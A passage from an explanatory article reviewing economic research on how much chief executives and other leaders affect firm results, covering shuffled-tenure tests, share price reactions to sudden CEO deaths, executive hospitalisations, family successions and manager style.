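Berry and Fowler convert the gap between real and shuffled fit into an effect size, but on a different scale from the CEO effect. In their simulations, leaders whose effects have one-ninth the standard deviation of the noise count as explaining a tenth of the variation, though they explain only about 1% of the variance. The last column of this table converts the estimates to approximate shares of variance. P is the proportion of shuffled orders that fit better than the real one.

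| Leaders and outcome | Real fit | Average shuffled fit | P | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 | 9% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 0.038 | 5% |
| US governors, employment | 45.0% | 50.1% | 0.998 | – |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.429 | – |
| Chief executives, ROA | 13.6% | 14.7% | 0.411 | – |
| Chief executives, cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 0.030 | 8% |
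| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 0.015 | 7% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA), wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.001 | 16% or more |

The business data covered nearly 600 major American companies from 1970 onwards. For both measures of return on assets, the real order of chief executives fitted slightly worse than the average shuffled order. Of the nine outcomes Berry and Fowler tested, only cash holdings passed the usual threshold of P below 0.05. This is weak evidence even for an influence on policy, because if chief executives affected none of the nine and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be 37%. Overheads came close, with P at 0.06 and a large gap between real and shuffled fit.

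The evidence of an effect is stronger for political leaders. Berry and Fowler estimate that a national leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth. They found some evidence of an effect in countries that were always autocracies, stronger evidence in countries that changed regime, and little in stable democracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, instead find that leaders in non-democratic countries are no more likely than those in democracies to have statistically significant effects. American governors seem to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Party doesn't explain the governors' effects, since removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans left the estimates almost unchanged.

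The clearest effects were in sport, where coaches affected the number of wins in all six professional and college leagues studied. The effects were larger in college football than in professional football, perhaps because college coaches also recruit the players. These results show that the test can detect leadership effects in noisy data, which makes it more informative that the test found none in company profits.

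### Why the null result for companies is not a zero

Berry and Fowler's test, like the CEO effect, detects only differences between leaders, so it should find nothing if boards hire equally capable people. Elections in stable democracies may likewise produce leaders of similar quality. A null result therefore casts doubt on large differences among the chief executives that firms already appoint, but it doesn't show how a firm would do without one.

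The test can also miss real differences between leaders. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, it reliably detected leader effects of about 3% of variance in most settings, and the company data gave it more statistical power than the data on national leaders. But the simulated noise was independent from year to year, and luck that lasts for several years makes differences between leaders harder to detect. Berry and Fowler also say they generally measure growth since the previous year. If they did this for ROA, an executive who raised it from 5% to 8% and held it there would show an improvement in only one year.

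They also assume that leaders affect results only while they serve, but a leader's results may be partly due to their predecessor. Quigley and Graffin found that the measured CEO effect rose slightly when they lagged performance by one year and fell substantially with lags of two or three years.

Dismissals are another possible problem, because a board that fires leaders after bad years links tenures to results even if leaders make no difference. Berry and Fowler show that this can bias their test in either direction. The risk seems small for chief executives. About 11% left in a typical year, and a one-standard-deviation increase in ROA reduced the chance of departure the next year by only half a percentage point. When Berry and Fowler simulated companies with this pattern and no leader effects, the test gave false positives at about the expected rate.

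Some researchers have instead tried to exclude luck by using prediction. A model can fit the luck in the data it learns from, but that luck should help little in predicting results it has not seen. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (2025) applies this idea to 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Information about the chief executive added little to predictions that already used information about the firm, and this held across close to 100 alternative models. However, the sample had fewer than 1.5 chief executives per firm, so most firms probably had only one. At those firms, the information about the firm may already reflect much of what the executive contributed.

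*Contextualized CEO Effect*, the abstract of a talk at the business school CEIBS, reports that neural networks using text about executives' biographies and their firms' circumstances explained 3.54 percentage points more of the variance in unseen results than models with less detailed data. This is some evidence that the CEO effect isn't zero. But certain kinds of firm may attract executives with certain biographies, in which case the biography would predict profits without the executive causing them.

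Chief executives probably differ in their effects on profit, but by less than the usual estimate of 15–20% suggests. Independent noise alone cannot explain all of that estimate, but nobody has yet shown how much of the rest is lasting luck. Estimates of a third or more look unreliable. Quigley and Hambrick's finding that the CEO effect rose after 1950 is more reliable, because it also appears in multilevel models, which remove independent noise. But the measured effect could have risen without any change in executives' influence if shocks to companies began to last longer.

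### Judging one person's record

Luck is a much greater problem when rating a particular leader. Berry and Fowler simulated NFL leagues in which all coaches were equally good, and looked at the best record that chance produced. Adam Walsh, who coached the Rams in 1945, had the best first season in the real league's history. In 62% of the simulated leagues, at least one coach had a first season as good. Walsh's next season was lacklustre, and he never coached professionally again.

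When Berry and Fowler used only the first four seasons of each coach's career, they could not show that any coach in NFL history was better than average. With five seasons, they could show this for Paul Brown of Cleveland. Luck is very unlikely to explain Bill Belichick's record over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, since only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record as good over that time.

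A chief executive's record is probably harder to interpret than a coach's, because companies have several aims and no fixed schedule of games. The 11% departure rate in Berry and Fowler's data suggests typical tenures of about nine years, longer than the four that Fitza cites, but even nine yearly results are few if luck carries over from year to year. The average result during a leader's time in office is therefore a poor measure of the leader, though it is the most natural one. Easterly and Pennings call it largely useless for national leaders and economic growth, and many of the leaders who had statistically significant effects in their analysis were surprises.

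Boards may still hire executives based on such records. *Study finds that choosing a lucky CEO means bad luck* (Bocconi University, 2023) describes Amore and Schwenen's research on the careers of lucky chief executives. In less competitive industries, luck made executives more attractive to other employers, and they changed jobs quickly and earned more. The companies that appointed them tended to perform worse and grow more slowly.

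## What happens when a chief executive dies

Since the 1980s, financial economists have used share price reactions to sudden deaths in office to estimate what individual executives are worth to shareholders. They use event studies, which measure abnormal returns in a short window around a piece of news. This approach avoids the luck that builds up in several years of company accounts.

### What the share price measures

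The method depends on the timing of a sudden death being unrelated to how the company is doing. Jenter and colleagues checked this for American listed firms. They left out ten suicides, which business troubles might have helped to cause, and found no sign of poor share returns in the two years before the other sudden deaths.

The death must also surprise investors, so Jenter and colleagues count it as sudden only if no sign of poor health preceded it. Heart attacks caused half of the sudden deaths in their data, and accidents caused a quarter.

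When the news comes out, investors revise their estimate of what the company will earn for them:

change in shareholder value = (value created by successor − value created by incumbent) − cost of transition − (successor's pay − incumbent's pay)

How a company's share price changes when its chief executive dies depends on what investors expect to follow. Suppose the company is worth $1 billion at the time. Investors expect the successor to create $25 million less value over the coming years than the late chief executive would have, the search and handover to cost $5 million, and the successor to be paid $10 million less over the same period. The company should then lose 25 + 5 − 10 = $20 million of its value, and its shares should fall by 2%.

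The stock price reaction therefore reflects the difference in value between the chief executive who died and the expected successor, not the loss from having no chief executive. It also includes pay and transition costs. At the firms Jenter and colleagues studied, the median wait for a permanent successor was 15 days, and 91% had named one within a year.

A rise in the share price after a chief executive dies points to a poor match or excessive pay. In an ideal market for executives, a death could never raise the price, because the board would already have hired any available candidate who was worth more to shareholders after pay.

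### Large reactions that cancel out

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 deaths of senior executives. Share prices barely moved on average, but returns varied more across firms than usual. Later studies mostly focused on the average, which was usually small. Across six studies that Jenter and colleagues list, including the 1985 paper, the average abnormal return on the announcement day ranged from −0.74% to +0.76%.

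Jenter and colleagues focus on the variation. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they identify 449 chief executives of American listed firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. Of these deaths, 152 were sudden, and share prices were available for 145. The sample includes Apple, Coca-Cola and McDonald's, but the median firm had $92 million in assets.

On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was −1.72%. Over the four days from the day before to two days after, it was −1.02%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But a tenth of the firms lost at least 13% over those four days, and another tenth gained at least 11%.

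Shares in small companies often move a good deal without such news. In a four-day window that ended seven trading days before the announcement, a tenth of the same firms lost at least 6.1% and a tenth gained at least 6.4%. The average move, up or down, was 4.0% in that window and 7.6% around the death. Deaths clearly move share prices, but ordinary moves are about half as large, so we can't attribute all of a 13% fall at one firm to the loss of its chief executive.

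The standard deviation of abnormal returns was about 3.7% two and three days before a death was announced and 7.85% on the day of the announcement. If ordinary news is independent of the death, the variances of their effects on returns add up, so the death's effect has a standard deviation of roughly √(7.85² − 3.7²), or about 7% of the value of the firm's shares.

We should expect an average near zero if boards draw successors from the same pool as the people they replace. Suppose half of all chief executives make their firm worth 5% more than an average one would, and the other half make it worth 5% less. When one dies, investors don't know which kind will come next, so they expect an average successor. The shares fall by about 5% if the dead executive was a good one and rise by about 5% if not. Once investors learn how good the successors are, about a quarter of the firms are worth 10 points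 more than before the death, a quarter are worth 10 points less, and half are worth the same. The average change is zero at both stages, even though choosing a good executive over a bad one changes a firm's value by 10 points.

Small samples made the averages even less informative. Most earlier studies covered between 24 and 81 chief executives. Four-day returns around a sudden death have a standard deviation of about 10%, so the average of 30 such returns has a standard error of 10 ÷ √30, or about 1.8 percentage points. A study of that size would often fail to detect a true average loss of 3%.

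### Whose death raises the share price

Jenter and colleagues found that the direction of the reaction depended on who had died and on what kind of firm they ran:

| Group | Deaths | Average four-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive under 59 | 78 | −3.4% |
| Chief executive aged 59–65 | 43 | +0.3% |
| Chief executive over 65 | 24 | +4.4% |
| Founder under 59 | 22 | −5.9% |
| Founder over 65 | 11 | +7.0% |
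| Under 8 years in post | 62 | −3.8% |
| Over 18 years in post | 30 | +2.1% |
| Smallest third of firms | 46 | −6.7% |
| Largest third of firms | 45 | +1.6% |
| Firm listed for six years or less | 53 | −4.0% |
| Firm listed for longer | 92 | +0.7% |

The average reaction to a founder's death was −1.0%, the same as for other chief executives, but this average is misleading because investors reacted in opposite ways to the deaths of young and old founders. The gap between the two groups was 13 percentage points. Johnson and colleagues had found a rise of 3.5% after founders' deaths and a fall of about 1.2% after those of other chief executives. That difference may partly reflect the ages of the founders in their sample.

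Expected retirement can explain some of the age pattern. A chief executive of 70 would probably have retired soon, so the death only brings forward a change that investors already expected, and the reaction should be small. This can't explain why shares rise when old chief executives die. Jenter and colleagues think that many old chief executives lower the value of their firms and that boards find it hard to remove founders and long-serving executives. A finer breakdown of their data fits this account. With other characteristics held constant, shares rose when an old chief executive with a long tenure died, but fell by 3.3% after the deaths of old chief executives who were neither founders nor long-serving. Boards can dismiss executives in this second group fairly easily, so those still in the job were probably adding value.

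Jenter and colleagues found little sign that shares rose after the death because an old founder had been blocking a takeover and investors now hoped for a bid. Firms whose shares rose most were no more likely than comparable firms to be sold within three years.

Small and newly listed firms probably lose more because the chief executive takes part in more of their decisions and fewer people there could take over. But age, tenure, size and the other characteristics together explained at most 35% of the variation in investors' reactions. Investors were either guessing or knew a lot about particular executives that these characteristics don't capture.

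### Pay and the cost of the handover

A share price leaves out whatever value the executive took in pay. If an executive creates $10 million more than any available successor would, and is paid $10 million more, the executive's death may not cost shareholders anything, even though the company has lost a valuable manager.

In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) used the sudden deaths of 149 top executives between 1991 and 2008, 81 of them chief executives, to estimate how executives and shareholders divide such gains. The average three-day return was −1.22%, again indistinguishable from zero, and the shares rose in 42% of cases. For each executive, they calculated how much the pay exceeded the norm for a firm of that size and industry, and multiplied the excess by the number of years the person would probably have stayed. For every dollar of this extra pay, shareholders lost about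 41 cents when the executive died. An executive who took an extra dollar therefore seems to have created $1.41 and kept 71% of it. For chief executives alone, the estimate was 65%.

From this split and the spread of share price reactions, Nguyen and Nielsen calculate that the difference between an executive's yearly contribution and a replacement's has a standard deviation of 5.6% of firm value. They call this an upper bound because they count every price movement as a sign of skill, and it is probably much too high. They multiply each reaction by more than three to add back the executives' share of the gains, which gives implausible results for large reactions. For example, if a chief executive whose death cut the share price by 13% had kept 65% of the gains, their extra pay would have come to 24% of the company's value.

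Actual changes in pay are far smaller. Jenter and colleagues could compare pay before and after 48 of the sudden deaths. The dead executive's yearly pay exceeded the successor's by at least 0.78% of the company's market value in only a tenth of these cases. Ten years of that difference would be worth about 5% of the company at their 10% discount rate. The median change in pay was 0.01% of market value a year, so savings on pay can't explain most of the large rises.

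Transition costs can't explain the rises either, since they only reduce value. They could explain some of the falls, but the price reaction wasn't clearly related to the speed of the succession or to whether the successor was an insider or an outsider. The timing of the price movements suggests that uncertainty about the succession plays some part. The average fall of 1.72% on the announcement day had disappeared three trading days later. Nguyen and Nielsen saw a similar rebound and note that it came on the days when firms tend to name an interim or permanent replacement.

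### Whether investors were right

All this evidence is about what shareholders believe, and they may overrate chief executives in general, as Rakesh Khurana suggested in a 2002 book about the search for charismatic chief executives. Jenter and colleagues therefore compared each firm's accounts for the last financial year before the death with those for two years after it. From each firm's change, they subtracted the change over the same period at up to five firms of similar size, in the same industry where possible.

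After sudden deaths, average ROA fell by 0.1 points and the average profit margin by 0.5 points relative to the comparison firms, and neither change was statistically significant. But individual firms' changes were typically further from the average than at comparison firms, by 1.3 points for ROA and 3.9 points for profit margin. The spread was especially wide after founders died.

The first share price reaction also predicted which firms would improve. This table divides the sudden deaths into thirds by four-day return and gives the change relative to comparison firms, in percentage points:

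| Outcome | Worst third of reactions | Middle third | Best third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROA | −3.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Profit margin | −10.1 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| Failure rate within three years | +8.5 | −3.1 | −5.7 |

The gaps between the worst and best thirds in ROA and profit margin are statistically significant. The 14.2-point gap in failure rates is the paper's most dramatic figure but also one of its weakest. Only 12 of the 138 firms failed, meaning they went bankrupt, closed or lost their stock exchange listing through financial distress. Each third has about 46 firms, so one failure changes a group's rate by about 2 points, and the whole gap amounts to six or seven companies. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

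These results don't suggest that investors overreacted. The median firm in the full sample had an ROA of 6%, and a permanent fall of 3.2 points from that level would more than halve its profit. Yet about seven in ten firms in the worst third lost less than 13% of their share value. Investors either expected profits to recover or were cautious about marking down the shares.

But part of the link between share prices and later profits would exist even if executives made no difference. The four-day returns also reflect ordinary news, and a firm whose shares drop because it has lost a big customer will tend to report lower profits later. It would be useful to check how well equally large price movements predict profits at firms where no chief executive has died. Investors may also have been too pessimistic about small firms, whose shares fell the most but whose operating results two years later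 were no worse than those of larger firms that had lost a chief executive.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce's *Managers with and without Style* (2013) provides the main evidence against large effects. Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so the paper measures variability directly. It finds that changes in firms' policies were no more variable than usual when chief executives left for reasons outside the board's control. Their *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), a summary of an earlier version that covers 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007, also reports no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after such departures. Large policy changes seemed to occur mainly when boards had chosen to replace the chief executive.

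Jenter and colleagues reply that Fee and colleagues had only 109 deaths and combined sudden ones with those that followed an illness. In Jenter and colleagues' own data, the spread of ROA changes was unusually wide after sudden deaths but not after 203 deaths that followed an illness, so combining the two would make any effect harder to see.

This answers one objection but raises another, because a firm whose chief executive dies of cancer also gets a new one. If executives differ greatly in their effect on profits, results should spread out after those deaths too. Jenter and colleagues suggest that an illness gives the board time to prepare, and that some of the change happens before the death. If so, part of the spread after sudden deaths comes from boards having to choose in a hurry, and a planned replacement would affect profits less than a sudden death does.

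Share prices moved in the same direction for ill chief executives as for old founders. In the 80 cases where Jenter and colleagues found an announcement that the chief executive was ill, the shares rose by an average of 2.05% over the four days around the later news of the death or resignation. Many of these executives had apparently stayed longer than shareholders wanted.

### Reactions since 1950

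*Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) measured the size of these reactions, regardless of direction, after 240 sudden deaths at American listed companies between 1950 and 2009. The reactions grew markedly over the three 20-year periods in the study. Carrier Management's *How have shareholders’ perceptions of significance of chief executive officers changed over time?* (2016) reports that both the rises and the falls became larger.

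This matches the growth of the CEO effect in Quigley and Hambrick's analysis of company accounts over the same six decades. The agreement adds some support because the two methods have different weaknesses. A long run of luck can inflate a CEO effect estimated from accounts, but it has little influence on how a share price moves in the days after a CEO's sudden death.

*Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance*, from Mendoza College of Business, says the researchers can't prove why the reactions grew, but that the most likely reason is that chief executives have become more important. The reactions could also look larger if news now reaches share prices faster, because more of the reaction would fall inside a short window. Or investors may have come to believe more strongly in the importance of chief executives, as the "romance of leadership" would predict, and share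 prices alone can't show whether they are right.

### Founders of young firms

The effects of deaths no longer cancel out on average when the people who died had founded young companies. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) studied Norwegian companies that began between 1999 and 2007 with one majority owner and at least one employee. In 205 of them, the founder died before the end of 2010. They compared each of these with a similar company that started in the same year and whose founder survived.

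A founder's death reduced the firm's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its probability of bankruptcy. Creditors rather than heirs bring about a bankruptcy in Norway, so families winding up unwanted businesses don't fully explain the closures. The firms showed no sign of catching up after four or five years, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery. The effects were weaker for firms more than seven years old when the founder died.

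A later version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. The main harm to small startups was closure, while larger ones grew less, with an average loss of sales of about 60%. Deaths at mature listed companies have a far smaller effect on average, although Jenter and colleagues note that profitability also fell after deaths at Danish companies, most of them private.

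A founder with four employees is often also the firm's best salesperson and the only one who knows how the product works. When the founder dies, the firm loses a fifth of its workforce as well as its leader. A sudden change of leader might also harm a young firm, whoever had been running it. Becker and Hvide tested this second possibility by comparing chief executives who had founded their firm with those who had not, and found much larger effects for the founders. The disruption of a handover therefore probably doesn't explain most of the damage, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a founder's decisions from that of their other work.

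Evidence about other members of startup teams helps explain why founders are so hard to replace. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used American census data to compare each of about 25,000 startups that had lost a member of their original team to an early death with a similar startup that had not. For corporations, the paper defines founders as people who were there from the start and were among the three highest earners in the first year, and early joiners as everyone else who worked there that year.

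A founder's death sharply reduced the firm's chance of survival within about a year. The death of an early joiner, who was very unlikely to own any of the business, cut employment and revenue by about 6%, and the drop persisted ten years later. The effect on employment was almost as large and lasting as that of a founder's death. When the person who died had joined in the second year, the firm recovered within two or three years.

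Choi and colleagues think the original team carries the firm's routines, relationships and unwritten knowledge, which a new recruit can't bring. On this view, much of the large difference between a founder and a replacement comes from the founder having been there while the company took shape. Even a skilled outsider with good judgement would lack that advantage, while an ordinary employee from the first year would have some of it.

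## Absences, successions and dismissals

An illness takes away much of an executive's time but, unlike a death, leaves the same person in post, so it provides the best available evidence on the harm absence does. A planned succession replaces the executive without the shock of a death, but somebody chooses both the timing and the successor. A dismissal also replaces the executive, but it usually follows bad results, which often improve on their own.

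### Chief executives in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) linked Denmark's national records of hospital stays to the accounts and chief executives' names that companies there must report, covering 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012. It compared a firm's results in years when its chief executive spent time in hospital with its results under the same person in other years. Lasting strengths of the firm or the executive are present in both sets of years, so they cancel out.

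A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating return on assets (profit before interest and tax, divided by assets) by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. For a firm with $10 million in assets, that is $50,000 less profit in a year. Firms did not hire or dismiss other senior managers unusually often around these stays, so the estimate mostly reflects the loss of the chief executive's full attention.

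The executives were probably away from work for much longer than they were in hospital. Danish employees who weren't hospitalised missed an average of seven days of work a year, while those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39. INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, puts the fall in profitability after a stay of five to seven days at 7%. If chief executives stay away as long as other employees do, that fall corresponds to losing about a seventh of the executive's working year. We can't scale this up to a whole year without a chief executive, because a firm would normally find a stand-in within weeks, and because decisions that can wait a month may not be able to wait a year.

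An earlier draft, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), covers 8,798 of the larger Danish firms and shows that the loss grew with the length of the CEO's hospital stay. Stays of one to four days had no detectable effect. Stays of at least five days lowered the return by 0.7 points, and stays of at least ten days by 1.1 points. Some of the effect remained the following year, but none was detectable the year after.

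Bad results might also make an executive ill, or an executive might choose a quiet year to have an operation. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon found similar losses when they counted only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. The losses also remained when they counted only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would postpone treatment. Executives might also hurry back to work when business is good, which would make short stays coincide with high profits. The researchers therefore predicted the length of each stay from how often other Danish patients with the same diagnosis had long stays, and the result held.

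When another senior manager went into hospital, the effect was about half as large. The paper's abstract calls chief executives unique, but half is a large effect for one subordinate, and most firms have several. The 2012 draft found no detectable effect for other managers, so this estimate may depend on the sample. *Employee health and firm performance* (2025) cites evidence that absence among ordinary staff also lowers productivity and operating returns, particularly in medium-sized and large firms. A firm can lose money when an easily replaceable person is away and nobody fills in, so the loss shows that the job needs doing but not that it needs rare talent.

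### Deaths in the chief executive's family

The same three economists had earlier studied bereavement in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010). When a relative dies, the chief executive stays in the job but probably gives the firm less attention, and the firm's troubles are unlikely to have caused the death. The paper covers 6,753 Danish firms where the chief executive or a close relative died between 1994 and 2002. The sample includes 1,015 deaths of chief executives.

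Relative to the industry, operating return on assets fell by an average of 1.8 points after the death of a chief executive and 0.7 points after the death of a chief executive's relative. The median falls were only 0.47 and 0.15 points, so a minority of firms with large falls account for much of the average. Most of the firms were small and private, but the falls appeared in firms of every size. The 5,559 deaths of board members and their relatives had no detectable effect.

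The largest losses followed the death of a child, and the next largest followed the death of a spouse. Deaths of parents and parents-in-law had no clear effect once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between firms. Some of the relatives may have worked for the firm, in which case it lost an employee as well as the executive's attention. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the return fell by 2.4 points after the death of a child under 16, though that estimate is based on only 68 cases.

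The gap in profitability was no longer significant after about three years, but firms did not make up the profit they had lost. This estimate combines executives' own deaths with those of their relatives, so it doesn't show whether successors eventually matched the people they replaced.

A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean the firm had a more capable chief executive. The paper illustrates this by treating performance as ability multiplied by effort. Suppose one manager has an ability of 10 and another has 20, and both normally work at an effort of 1. If grief cuts the first manager's effort to 0.8 but doesn't affect the second's, performance falls from 10 to 8 under the less capable manager and stays at 20 under the more capable one.

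The paper also examines whether firms simply need somebody to sign off decisions. Losses were significant only in industries with fast-growing employment, high investment or high research spending. This suggests that the quality of an executive's decisions matters, because executives in those industries have more to decide. But firms in the other industries may have had better plans for covering an absence.

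### Choosing a relative as successor

*Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) studied 5,334 planned and unplanned successions in Danish firms between 1994 and 2002. In a third of them, the new chief executive was related to the old one by blood or marriage. From the three years before a succession to the three years after it, average profitability relative to the industry barely changed at firms that chose a relative and rose by 1.3 points at the others.

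The gap of 1.4 points might not be the relatives' fault. They tended to take over smaller and more profitable firms, and a family may look for an outsider only when it sees trouble or a big opportunity ahead. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues needed something that influenced the choice of successor but had no other connection with the firm's prospects. Economists call this an instrumental variable, or instrument. They used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, in four steps:

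1. Divide the 4,692 departing chief executives who had children by the sex of the first child. Chance decides this, and the two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profitability.
2. Compare their successors. A relative took over at 29.4% of firms where the first child was a girl and 39.0% where it was a boy, a difference of 9.6 percentage points.
3. Compare the results. The change in profitability around the succession was 1.2 points worse where the first child was a boy.
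4. Attribute this shortfall to the firms whose choice of successor changed. Among 1,000 firms, having a boy first leads about 96 more to choose a relative. If the average for all 1,000 is 1.2 points lower and the other 904 are unaffected, those 96 must have lost 1.2 ÷ 0.096, or about 12.5 points each.

The paper's own estimate of the loss, from unrounded figures, is 12.6 points. It falls to about 9 points after adjustments for size, age and earlier profitability, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16. The average firm in the data had an operating return of 6.5%, so a loss of 9 points would exceed its entire profit. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of four points or more.

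The last step also magnifies any error about tenfold. If having a boy first lowered profitability by even 0.3 points for some reason other than the choice of successor, the estimated loss would be about 3 points too high. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) describes ways this could happen. Finnish entrepreneurs whose first child was a girl went on to have slightly more children, and sons were more likely than daughters to work in the family firm before the succession. The Danish data are partly reassuring, since the number of children was almost the same whether the first was a boy or a girl.

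Domnisoru and Miller found that children who took over Finnish firms did not systematically underperform, although other relatives did. But their estimates from the first-child method were too imprecise to be conclusive. They also cite a Norwegian study that traced the harm largely to sons who had never worked outside the family firm, and a Swedish one that found no harm. By contrast, VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* describes a survey of more than 2,700 firms, many in emerging economies. Choosing a relative probably does harm some firms, but the Danish estimate of 9 points is a poor guide to the typical loss.

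Family successions are still informative because they bring in people whom a board might never have considered. In the Danish data, 29% of unrelated successors had recently run another company, compared with 15% of relatives, and 45% had attended college, compared with 28%. Who takes over could therefore matter a lot across this wider group, even if it matters little among the people boards normally appoint.

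### Why firms recover after a dismissal

Suppose 100 firms have equally good chief executives and normally earn 8%. Each year, luck adds 4 points at half of the firms and subtracts 4 at the other half. The boards of the 50 firms that earned 4% dismiss their chief executives and hire others who are just as good. Luck is random again the next year, so these firms average 8%, a gain of 4 points, while the 50 firms that kept their chief executives fall from 12% to an average of 8%. The dismissals made no difference, but they appear to have improved results by 8 points relative to the other firms.

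An unusually bad result is likely to include some bad luck, so the next result tends to be closer to normal, an effect called regression to the mean. To separate this effect from that of a dismissal, researchers usually compare firms that dismissed their chief executive with firms that had an equally bad year and kept theirs.

Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues made a similar adjustment for regression to the mean. Firms that chose an unrelated successor had been 0.85 points below their industry's average profitability before the succession, and then gained 1.3 points. The gain was 1.1 points when measured against firms in the same industry with similar earlier results, so regression to the mean explained little of it. But not all of these successions were dismissals, and the firms had been only slightly below average. The adjustment should matter more for firms that dismissed an executive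 after a terrible year.

Firms with identical results can differ in ways that only their boards know about. For example, a board may keep a chief executive whose factory burned down but dismiss one who overpaid to acquire a rival. Profits will recover more easily from the fire than from the acquisition.

Accounting can add to the apparent recovery. A new chief executive may write off doubtful assets in the first year and blame the predecessor for the loss. The firm then has fewer assets on its books, so the same profit gives a higher return on assets in later years.

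### The expulsion of Jewish managers in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany forced out many senior managers for reasons that had nothing to do with their performance. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) covers about 30,000 senior positions at 655 firms listed in Berlin. In 1932, people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of these positions. Their share fell by about a third in 1933, the year the Nazis took power, and was practically zero by 1938. Some of those forced out were Christians with one Jewish grandparent.

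Firms that had employed Jewish managers lost 22% of their senior managers on average. Their share prices fell by about 10% relative to firms that had employed none, and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5%, and return on assets by 4.1 percentage points. Besides the far greater harm they did to the people themselves, the expulsions reduced the total value of firms listed in Berlin by 1.8% of Germany's gross national product, according to an estimate by Huber and colleagues.

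Other anti-Semitic measures could have damaged the same firms, but the losses also appeared among firms that the Nazi government favoured. They remained after adjustments for Jewish shareholders, retail boycotts and the removal of lower-ranking Jewish employees. By contrast, the share prices of firms that the public regarded as Jewish fell only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943.

Share prices fell only at firms where the expelled managers had accounted for a large share of the university-educated managers or of the firm's connections to other companies. Losing a large share of the experienced managers was not enough to lower prices. Prices also fell when firms lost senior managers below the top post, which fits the Danish finding that other managers' absences are costly too.

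These firms lost about a fifth of their senior managers, so the 10% fall is not an estimate of what one chief executive is worth. They also had to find replacements at the same time as many other firms, after persecution had removed some of the best-qualified candidates in the country. This shortage probably helps explain why the losses lasted so long, and a firm that loses one executive in normal times would not face it.

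## Whether managers carry a style from firm to firm

Deaths, absences and dismissals each involve one firm at a time, but some managers run two firms in turn, which gives researchers another way to separate a manager's effect from the company's. If debt rises at both firms while the same manager is there, the manager is more likely to be the cause than anything specific to either firm. Economists call a lasting habit like this a management style. A style concerns policies, such as how much a firm borrows or how many companies it buys, so a manager can have a strong style without being better than others at making a profit.

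### How two jobs separate the manager from the firm

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, set out the method that most later researchers have followed. Their regression is

y = α(year) + γ(firm) + βX + λ(manager) + ε

Here y is one firm's policy in one year, such as its debt as a share of its capital. The term α is the usual level for that year, and γ is the usual level for that firm. X stands for conditions that change over time, such as the firm's size and cash flow, and β measures their effects. The manager fixed effect is λ, and ε is the remainder.

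Suppose debt is normally 30% of capital at a brewery and 20% at a shipping line. One manager runs each firm for half of the years on record, and during those years debt is 40% at the brewery and 30% at the shipping line. Debt is 10 points above normal at both firms, so the manager's λ is 10 points. We can calculate this only because the manager changed firms. If the manager had run the brewery throughout, we couldn't separate the manager's effect from the brewery's own.

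Bertrand and Schoar could in principle have estimated a λ for a manager who served at a single firm for only part of the record. But that λ would also have included the effects of anything else that happened to the firm in those years, so they estimated one only for managers who had moved between firms.

Even for managers who switch firms, a large manager effect (λ) doesn't prove that a style moved with the person. If debt had risen by 10 points at the brewery and stayed the same at the shipping line, the manager's estimated λ would have been 5 points. Because a large change at one firm can produce a manager effect, showing that a style carried over requires a separate test.

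### Which policies moved with the manager

Bertrand and Schoar followed about 500 senior managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two firms. Only 117 had been chief executive at both. The rest had held another senior post, such as finance director or head of a division, in at least one of them.

The table gives the percentage of variation in each policy that the regression explained, adjusted for the number of labels. The last column instead comes from the separate test of whether a manager's record at the first firm predicted the record at the second. The 0.40 for debt means that if a manager's first firm had 10 points more debt than expected while the manager was there, the second had 4 points more than expected on average.

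| Policy or result | No manager labels | With chief executives | With all managers | Carry-over to second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% | 0.05 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Debt | 39% | 39% | 41% | 0.40 |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 78% | 80% | 0.74 |
| Dividends | 65% | 71% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Overheads | 46% | 83% | 83% | 0.14 |
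| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% | 0.31 |
| Operating cash flow on assets | 34% | 39% | 39% | 0.18 |

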